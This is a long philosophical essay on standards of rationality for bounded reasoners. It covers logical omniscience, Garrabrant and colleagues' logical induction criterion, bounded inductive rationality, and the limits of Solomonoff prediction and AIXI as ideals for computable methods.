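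Someone with no records or feedback has to judge which familiar problems a new one resembles, which is much like choosing a prior. Coherence does not settle that choice. *Cognitive success* argues that coherent probabilities protect people from sure loss but predict well only when combined with a good method of learning from experience, and that no such method is best everywhere. Some methods have guarantees that need no prior. In *Attractivity Weighting*, Thorn and Schurz describe a relative of take-the-best that uses a weighted average of the most successful cues. In the long run, it is certain to do at least as well as the best single cue. Take-the-best has no such guarantee, and neither rule has one for the first few predictions.

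Whether the ideal helps someone choose a method depends on which methods she can use. Coherence alone doesn't settle whether to use take-the-best or regression. But a Bayesian analysis with a suitable prior led to methods that beat both tallying and regression on all 20 data sets, so the ideal is still useful to a statistician who can run those methods. Someone comparing two cities from memory can't run them, but if she knows how often each of her simple rules has been right about similar cities, she can choose a rule without asking what a perfect Bayesian would think.

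## What standard fits a reasoner who does not yet know what logic implies?

The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is probably too far out for anyone ever to calculate. If Ruth has to judge how likely it is to be a 7, one in ten seems reasonable, because there are ten digits and she knows nothing that favours one over another. But the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so if she is certain of those, coherence requires her credence to be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that, oddly, a perfect Bayesian would be as sure of such a digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a coherent person is at least as sure of what a statement implies as of the statement itself.

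Measuring incoherence doesn't help Ruth either. Only one set of credences about the digit is coherent, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, so her distance from coherence is the same as her inaccuracy. With 0.1 in each digit, her squared distance is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. If she picked a digit at random and became certain of it, her squared distance would be 0 if she was right and 2 if she was wrong, which averages 1.8. Giving each digit 0.1 is the better policy, but advising her to move towards coherence amounts to telling her to find out the digit.

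### Early repairs

In 1967 Leonard Savage used the example of a distant digit of π to criticise the theory he had helped to found. Under that theory, someone betting on the digit would have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than they could win. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to him the idea that people with nothing better to go on should match their credences to how often similar claims are true. This idea describes what a repaired theory should achieve but does not provide one.

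Ian Hacking proposed such a standard in the same year, replacing logic with knowledge. The usual axioms require a credence of 1 in whatever is true in every possibility. For Hacking, a possibility is anything the person does not know to be false, and someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. Ruth may therefore keep her credence of 0.1 until she learns the digit, and a Dutch book counts against her only if the bookmaker knows no more than she does. But this standard permits too much, because it also allows her a credence of 0.9 that the digit is a 7, as long as her credences in the other nine digits add up to 0.1.

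Daniel Garber's 1983 repair addressed a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein found that general relativity gave the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But someone already certain of the shift learns nothing by conditionalising on it again. Garber suggested that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. Garber treated "the theory implies the shift" as a basic sentence with its own credence. His main requirement was that people give zero credence to the possibility that the theory is true and implies the shift but the shift does not occur.

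Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory. She thinks the theory is 80% likely to imply the shift if it is true and 30% likely if it is false. When she learns that the theory does imply the shift, her credence in it should rise to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4. Garber weakens the standard only partly, because he still requires certainty about every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", and even those can take too long to check.

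Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory requires credences to be coherent only within a finite set of sentences that the person is considering, and only given the deductions she is able to make. If Ruth considers just the ten claims about the digit, a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent, but it would stop being coherent if she added every step of the calculation and followed them all through.

There is a good reason not to apply coherence to the whole of arithmetic at once. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir studied probabilities that give every arithmetical truth a value of 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that nobody can define such probabilities in the language of arithmetic, let alone calculate them. Such a definition would let us define arithmetical truth as having a probability of 1, but the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic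 can pick out all its truths. Mercier and colleagues then try requiring certainty only of what the axioms prove, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

### Is omniscience an ideal at all?

These repairs leave open whether Ruth's credence of 0.1 is a shortcoming. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) argues that it is, though only by a very demanding standard. Smithies regards logical omniscience as a true account of how people ideally ought to think, whereas some philosophers regard it as a harmless side effect of the mathematics, like the fractional animals in an ecologist's population model.

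Like Carr, Smithies has to explain why the ideal requires knowing all of logic but not everything else, a question Richard Foley had raised as an objection. He imagines a demon that fills someone's senses with illusions. Most of her beliefs about the world may then be false, but she may still be perfectly rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them for that reason, it has damaged her rationality. He thinks the difference is that a logical truth itself gives everyone the strongest possible justification for believing it, and experience only helps people use that justification.

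The demon story shows that a rational person can't be wrong about too much elementary logic, but Smithies needs a stronger conclusion. Someone who accepts contradictions can hardly reason at all, while Ruth can reason well without knowing a remote digit of π. Smithies allows for cases like hers by adding that ordinary standards of rationality, unlike ideal ones, take human limits into account. This brings his position close to Carr's view that the ideal "ought" holds none of those limits fixed.

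In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper argues that even an ideally rational person would sometimes doubt a logical truth. He returns to the logician who proves a theorem and then learns that she was drugged. Even if she in fact never makes mistakes, whether the drug affects her is an empirical question, and she has no evidence that she is immune. To remain certain of the theorem, she would have to assume that the warning was misleading, which seems dogmatic. Skipper concludes that if ideal rationality requires people to fit their beliefs to their evidence, it can't also require logical omniscience.

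Smithies answers that the warning prevents ordinary people from using their justification, but not someone who is perfectly sensitive to logic. On his view, she should think that her proof is probably flawed and that the theorem is certainly true. Skipper objects that she would then have to attribute her correct belief to luck. He also objects to the idea of a justification that nobody could use. A baseball fan who has good evidence that the Red Sox will win, but believes it out of wishful thinking, could base his belief on that evidence instead. An ordinary logician who has taken the drug cannot do this, because the warning is a reason not to trust her proof.

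Skipper's argument assumes that evidence about one's own reasoning bears on what one should believe about the theorem, which some philosophers deny. Skipper would allow Ruth to be unsure of the digit but doesn't settle how unsure, and Smithies's ordinary standards don't settle it either.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that does eventually lead to one in ten. Like Hacking, they weaken the Dutch book argument, but they limit how fast the bookmaker can calculate rather than what he knows. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the result as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

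A credence in a sentence is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner publishes a list of prices and has to buy or sell tickets at those prices. A slow process also generates proofs. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader computes its trades from all the prices so far, and the time this takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a trader efficiently computable.

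They also need a way to value tickets before anyone knows which sentences are true. They do this with plausible worlds. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes true everything that the process has proved by then. A trader exploits the prices if the set of values

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world that is plausible on day n}

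has a lower limit but no upper limit, where Tᵢ stands for its trades on day i and W(…) for what they are worth in W. So the trader is never down by more than some fixed amount, but there is no limit to how far ahead it can get. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one ticket on it a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader can never lose more than 4.50. From day 10 on, every ticket is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 0.50 a day without limit.

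A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30, spending 5 in total. Once the process proves "A or B", the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would give the probability that a sentence has a proof. Logical induction instead values tickets in plausible worlds, so the credences in a sentence and its negation can sum to 1 even if neither has a proof.

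### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. They begin with a single trader and look for prices at which it can't make money. This would be impossible if traders could react to prices in any way they liked. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50" is true at any price below 0.50, so a trader should buy it, and false at any other price, so the trader should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

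To find such prices for many sentences at once, they use a rule that adjusts each price by the number of tickets the trader wants:

new price = old price + tickets demanded, but never below 0 or above 1.

If a trader wants 2 × (0.7 − price) tickets, the rule leaves only a price of 0.7 unchanged, and at that price the trader wants none. If a trader wants to buy at every price, the rule raises the price to 1, where a ticket can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some list of prices unchanged. The program tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to an unchanged list that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whatever the world is like, so the trader gains less than 1 over all the days.

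The second step extends this to every efficiently computable trader. The program adds these traders from a list, one a day, and gives each a series of budgets (1, 2, 3 and so on) that it can't overspend. It then combines them into one large trader, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If any single trader could exploit the prices, the large trader could too, because its share of that trader's winnings would have no limit, while the weighted losses of all the others could never exceed 2. But the program sets the prices so that the large trader never gains as much as 1, so no trader on the list exploits them.

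### What follows from the criterion

The first result is that every price settles. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket at 0.40 and sell it at 0.60, never risking more than 0.40. The second is that the prices are coherent in the limit. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 0.10 a day. If two sentences were mutually exclusive and the price of "one or the other" settled at something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could profit every day by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one.

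It is easy to become certain of every theorem eventually. A program could give every sentence a credence of 0 until it found a proof, and a credence of 1 from then on. What makes logical induction interesting is that the prices become reasonable long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although the proofs get longer and longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

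Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, even if its proof won't appear for another million years.

Here again, a trader would otherwise profit. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n fell below 0.90 again and again. A trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect 1, and then look for the next ticket below 0.90. It would make at least 0.10 each time, so its total profit would grow without limit, while it never had more than 0.90 at risk. The trader only needs to notice that sentences from this list keep turning out to be true; it doesn't need to understand the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

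The criterion also leads to sensible credences when there is no way to tell which sentences are true. Suppose a computer program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but takes far too long to run. As n grows, the prices on day n of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" for the nth input come to sum to nearly 1, although nobody has run the program. For remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits among which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. That seems to be true of π, and if it is, the criterion gives the result Savage wanted without a separate rule requiring it.

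If the axioms settle a sentence neither way, its price ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one ticket at 0.50, another at 0.25, another at 0.125 and so on. The trader would never spend more than 1 in total but would own an unlimited number of tickets, all of which pay out in some plausible world.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a theory of this kind, and show that logical inductors have twelve of them. No logical inductor can have all seventeen. One of the properties, proposed by Gaifman, is that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a generalisation should approach certainty in it, and no computable method can satisfy this and also be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor's credence in a generalisation may therefore settle below 1 even if the generalisation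 holds for every number the inductor checks.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these results are about what happens eventually. A logical inductor whose prices were all set to zero on day 23, or for the first billion days, would still meet the criterion, because traders could make only a limited profit on those days. The criterion therefore doesn't forbid any particular credence today. A good learner's credences about such digits would end up at Ruth's one in ten, but they might still be far from it when she bets.

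It is also impossible to calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave a deadline for a theorem's price to pass each level below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. A program could search for a proof of any given sentence while checking for a missed deadline, and it would eventually find one or the other. It could therefore determine whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for arithmetic.

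The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it searches blindly through lists of prices and consults an ever longer list of traders. It cannot focus on the sentence someone wants to know about, so it does not answer Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope that a version restricted to a narrow subject and a few fast traders might work, but they leave this to be tested by experiment.

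*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Such a program either finds a proof in the time available or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could gradually become more confident during the search. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using Dutch books with limited bookmakers to define understanding for language models and to train them.

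### From beliefs to decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to choices. In each of a series of decisions, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The agent is rational, in the paper's sense, if it meets two conditions.

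1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment, which varies, and a ticket that pays the value of some remote binary digit of π, 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the promise is always accurate, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the ticket pays 0.50 on average, enough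 to meet this promise or one of 0.499. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 0.50 and the sure payment. By the first condition, the agent has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking the ticket when the sure payment is below 0.50 and the payment when it is above. If the payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent will earn 0.625 on average, compared with 0.50 for always taking the payment or always taking the ticket.

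Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but each receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so none is permanently excluded. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

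This approach also handles choices that a logically omniscient agent cannot. Suppose one option pays 0.50 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always chose the better option would know its choice in advance, and would then have a reason to choose the other option. The bounded agent learns from its rewards to take the 0.50 almost every time.

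Under bounded optimality, the best program for making a single bet on a digit of π is one that names the right digit, which takes almost no time to run on a given machine. A designer would have to know the digit to pick that program, so the standard still requires omniscience, but of the designer instead of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how an agent should learn over many decisions, but they give up any advice about a single one. They argue that no theory could specify how people should best use ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or at what odds they should bet on an unproved conjecture.

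The theory's second condition, which requires an agent to keep testing generous promises, would be dangerous in many real situations because the agent will sometimes follow a bad one. That does little harm when the worst result is a reward of 0 and another decision follows, but it would be a poor rule for someone choosing between mushrooms that might be poisonous. The theory also considers only the reward from the current decision, so it leaves out any effect that decision has on later ones.

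### Changing one's mind without new evidence

If Ruth spends an hour calculating and becomes more confident that some digit is a 7, she has made no new observation of the world. Conditionalisation requires evidence, and a perfect Bayesian would already have known anything she could learn by calculating. Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* addresses this problem. The name comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose rule allows people to learn without becoming certain of anything. Demski goes further and argues that a rational change of credence need not follow any rule that the person could have stated in advance.

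His case rests on the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation assuming that the bookmaker knows beforehand which pieces of evidence Ruth might receive and how she would respond to each. If she is going to think about the problem and see where she ends up, he has no such list and can't plan his bets. Some restrictions still apply to her credences. If her credence is 0.1 today and she expects it to be 0.3 tomorrow on average, he can buy tickets from her now and expect to sell them back at a profit. Her credence also shouldn't move up and down for ever. Demski treats logical induction as the precise version of this view, since its prices satisfy such restrictions but need not follow Bayes' rule from day to day.

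If Ruth expects to be more confident tomorrow because somebody is going to drug her, however, she has no reason to raise her credence today. So the restriction applies only to changes that she regards as improvements in her thinking, and she needs some way to identify them.

### Coherence as a consequence

The logical induction criterion can be defined using only traders, a limit on computing time, a supply of proofs and a way to value tickets, without referring to coherent credences or a perfect reasoner. Coherence, which Bayesians usually take as an axiom, then follows as a theorem about the values the prices converge to.

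The justification is less independent of the ideal. Losing without limit to opponents who risk only a fixed amount is plainly bad, but Garrabrant and colleagues measure the traders' gains in worlds that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything proved so far. *Market Logic I* points out that the method approximates ordinary probability only because it assumes classical logic in this way. The standard no longer requires a perfect reasoner, but its scoring still uses the logic she would have followed. Oesterheld and colleagues rely less on classical logic because their agents learn from the rewards they actually receive. They leave open whether their conditions could be strengthened to make an agent's opinions coherent.

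The third question, whether the ideal still settles any comparison between the options people have, depends on how long they can wait. In the limit, the ideal adds nothing to the criterion, which already leads to coherence. But suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.2 in each of the ten possible digits. A logical inductor could have these credences on any finite number of days. Ordinary coherence, applied as Gaifman suggested to just the ten claims she is considering, rules them out now. If she lowered each credence to 0.1, her inaccuracy would fall from 1.00 to 0.90, whatever the digit is.

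## Can an ideal that nothing can compute guide what can be computed?

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences is far too slow to use, but a computer could in principle run it. No computer could carry out Solomonoff prediction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 as a method for predicting any sequence of symbols. Its admirers still treat it as the ideal that practical prediction methods should approximate.

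### Every program is a hypothesis

Suppose someone has seen the bits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff treats every computer program whose output starts with these bits as a hypothesis about where they came from. One program prints "01" over and over, and another prints "0101010101" and then 1s forever. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If the first program has 10 bits and the second has 20, the first gets 1,024 times as much weight. If these were the only two programs that fitted the data, the next bit would be 0 with probability 1,024/1,025.

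In general, as *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out, the probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), for every program p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is a is P(xa) / P(x), where xa is x followed by a. The programs can be in any universal language, meaning one that can express every computation, as long as no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.

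The method learns well. If some program of k bits prints an entire infinite sequence, the predictor will give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less no more than k times. That program always contributes 2^(−k) to P(x), so P(x) never falls below 2^(−k). But P(x) is at most the product of the probabilities the predictor has given to the bits so far, and each probability of one half or less at least halves that product, so more than k of them would push P(x) below 2^(−k).

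A similar result covers sources that involve chance. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a version of Marcus Hutter's proof that the total expected squared error, over an unlimited number of predictions, is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the process. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the expected squared error averages less than 0.0007 over the first million predictions.

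### A sequence for every predictor to get wrong

Using the formula requires knowing which programs would eventually print the data. Some programs run for years before printing another bit, others never print one, and no general method can tell them apart. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of P(x) would only rise towards the correct value. But a prediction is one such sum divided by another, so the estimated prediction can move either way, and nobody can tell how far it is from the correct value.

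No cleverer method can get equally good predictions without this search. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown this in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Putnam wanted such a logic to detect every computable pattern eventually. He also wanted it to be computable, since he thought of it as "a design for a 'learning machine'" (quoted by Mercier and colleagues). He proved that nothing can meet both conditions.

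*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor, we compute the probability it assigns to the first bit being 1. We then set that bit to whichever value has the lower probability, or to 0 if there is a tie. We give the predictor this bit as input and repeat the steps for the second bit and each one after it. The table shows this procedure for a predictor that assigns a 1 the probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

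| Bits so far | Predicted probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |

The sequence is the simple alternation 010101…, but the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. A programmer could add a check for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would fail in the same way on some other sequence. Because the improved predictor is computable, that sequence is too, and Solomonoff's predictor would learn it after a limited number of mistakes.

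This also rules out a best computable approximation. Let A be any computable predictor, and let B be the predictor that is certain of A's bad sequence. Let C give every string the average of the probabilities that A and B give it. C never gives a string less than half the probability that A does, so its total logarithmic loss is never more than 1 bit greater than A's. On the bad sequence, A loses at least 1 bit per symbol, while C loses at most 1 bit in total. C has a bad sequence too, so the same construction improves on C, and so on.

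*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) takes a much larger step of this kind. Primitive-recursive programs fix the number of times each loop will run before it starts, so they always finish, though they may take an astronomically long time. Leshem combines all primitive-recursive predictors into one computable predictor whose long-run error rate on any sequence is no higher than any of theirs. The combined predictor can't be primitive-recursive itself. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while the error rate of a suitable version of the combined predictor falls to zero. The same technique works for still larger classes of predictors, but not for all computable predictors at once.

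### Two excuses that conflict

Solomonoff prediction also depends on the choice of programming language. In another universal language, the program whose output ends in 1s might be 10 bits long and the one that repeats "01" might be 20. Someone using that language would be almost certain that the next bit is 1. The usual defense is that the choice doesn't matter in the long run. A translator from one language to the other has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the lengths of the shortest programs by at most a constant. With enough data from a computable source, predictions based on the two languages will almost certainly converge.

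The usual defense of an uncomputable ideal is that people can use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this defense conflicts with the appeal to convergence, because the uncomputable predictors converge with one another but their computable approximations do not always do so. For example, on predictor A's bad sequence, predictor C becomes almost certain of each correct bit, while A never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%. If two people approximate the ideal with A and C, no amount of shared evidence from this sequence will bring them to agree.

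A defender cannot avoid Putnam's argument by letting the approximation use more computing time as the data grow. The argument applies to the whole procedure if the rule for how long to compute before each prediction is computable, and nobody can follow a rule that isn't.

Most good predictors will probably never be run on a sequence designed to defeat them. But relying on this means making an assumption about which sequences the world contains, and Solomonoff's method was attractive because it seemed to need no assumption beyond computability.

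### Reliable, or as good as anything else?

Even that assumption is open to question. The statistician Mark Schervish once remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not bound by the limits on what statisticians can compute. Sterkenburg therefore considers a more modest aim, which is for a universal predictor to do about as well as any method people could use, rather than to succeed on every sequence nature might produce. This requires no assumption about nature, because people can use only computable methods. The mixture of all computable predictors achieves this aim, but it is not computable, so people could not use it.

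Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, avoided part of this problem by widening the class of hypotheses to allow programs that may stop printing and probabilities that a computer can only approach from below. This wider class does contain a universal member, the sum P(x). But the predictions calculated from P(x) can't even be approached from below, and Sterkenburg shows that weakening the computability requirement further leads to the same conflict.

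People also often say the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, because it gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2016) rejects this in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. Mixing all of Levin's hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights gives the same family of predictors as using program lengths. These predictors succeed because they leave out no computable source, and Sterkenburg considers this an assumption about the world rather than a discovery about simplicity.

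Sterkenburg's criticism of the advice to approximate the ideal is more damaging. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal language whose first few programs imitate it, so that the predictor counts as an approximation. No computable approximation succeeds on all computable sources, which is the one property that made the ideal attractive. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to study the assumptions that their methods inevitably involve.

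### When a bad prior ruins an agent

The choice of language matters even more for an agent that acts. Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an uncomputable ideal agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that might be generating what it sees, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

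Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this agent can behave. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent's prior gives a probability of 10/11 to a world where any departure from some routine brings zero reward forever, and spreads the rest over all computable worlds. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.2 from the routine, it will stick to it, because a departure would be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it brought the maximum reward in every other world. While the agent follows the routine, that world produces observations with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture of worlds, so nothing the agent observes makes that world less probable.

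A prior of this kind can make AIXI follow a rule that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing. It can also bring AIXI close to the lowest possible score on the intelligence measure if the measure uses a different language. An agent that does nothing can score almost as high as possible if the measure's language is chosen suitably. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

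A bad prior does less lasting harm to a predictor than to an agent, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it expected, while an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that exploration can reduce the problem, for example if the agent sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its credences, and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent that explores enough to overcome any prior has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

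These priors come from peculiar languages, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural. But nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Requiring a short translation into some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a language.

### Methods the ideal inspired

Veness and colleagues defend AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that can guide the design of practical agents, and they built such an agent to support this view. For prediction, they replaced the mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, a data compression method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995.

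Context-tree weighting predicts each bit from the few bits before it. A tree specifies how many of them matter. For example, the last bit might be enough if it was 0, while after a 1 one also has to look at the bit before. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the method averages the predictions of all of them, giving larger trees less weight. It does this exactly, and has to update only six numbers or pairs of numbers' worth of records after each bit, because it combines the trees branch by branch. At each branching point n, as *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) sets out, it calculates

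P(n) = ½ × (probability if the tree stops at n) + ½ × P(n0) × P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the two branches that look one bit further back.

A tree that always uses exactly the last two bits has a weight of 2^(−7) in this mixture. By the same reasoning as for C, the method loses at most 7 bits in total compared with a predictor that used this tree from the start. The proof makes no reference to Solomonoff. Even the theorem that Veness and colleagues use to motivate AIXI holds for any countable mixture of models, and the mixture of all programs is one case.

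The other main example is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In its simplest form, it recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. Suppose the data are 10,000 bits, of which 2,000 are 1s. Treating them as tosses of a fair coin requires 10,000 bits. Stating the number of 1s takes 14 bits, and with a code suited to a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time, the data take about 7,219 more. The biased coin is the better hypothesis because the total is only 7,233.

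In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald describes the practical method as a scaled-down version of Solomonoff's, with codes simple enough that a computer can always find the shortest description. Rissanen did not know of Solomonoff's work, however, and drew on Andrey Kolmogorov's work on the shortest program for a string. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had already published a very similar principle in 1968, which Wallace had developed without knowing of Kolmogorov's idea. So the ideal helped to inspire Rissanen's version, but people could reach the method without it.

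In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) try to derive the minimum description length principle from Bayes' rule and the universal prior. Their derivation requires the data to be random relative to every hypothesis under consideration, in a sense that no program can check in general.

The modern justification, which Grünwald and Roos (2019) present in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, needs neither. Suppose someone has to assign probabilities to two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The bias that best fits each result in hindsight gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails 1, and each mixed result 1/4. These add up to 2.5, so dividing each by 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Whatever happens, this assignment falls short of the best bias in hindsight by log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. Any other assignment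 falls further short for at least one result. The guarantee holds even if neither toss came from a coin with a fixed bias, so it is consistent with Rissanen's refusal to assume that any model is true.

### Is the universal ideal still needed?

Neither method needs a universal predictor in its definition, which answers the first question about displacement. Their justification doesn't need one either, because the guarantees compare each method with the best model in a chosen class. The guarantees don't justify the choice of class. Someone who expects patterns longer than five bits needs deeper trees, and that expectation has to come from knowledge of the problem. The ideal would include every computable model, which no usable method can do. Both methods make Solomonoff's prior unnecessary, but they still rely on probability theory and so still require coherence.

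Perfect play settles which of two chess moves is better, but Solomonoff's theory has no single ideal that could settle which of two usable predictors is better, because the ideal depends on the programming language. Suppose that after 0101010101, one forecaster gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The first is closer to the ideal if the language makes the repeating program short, and the second is closer if the language instead makes a program that continues with 1 short. C is a better predictor than A in any language, but the proof uses only their scores, not the ideal.

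If one language were correct, the ideal would rank the two forecasters even though nobody could calculate the ranking. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a particular language would amount to an argument for particular assumptions about the data. Someone with good reasons for those assumptions could build them directly into a method a computer can run.
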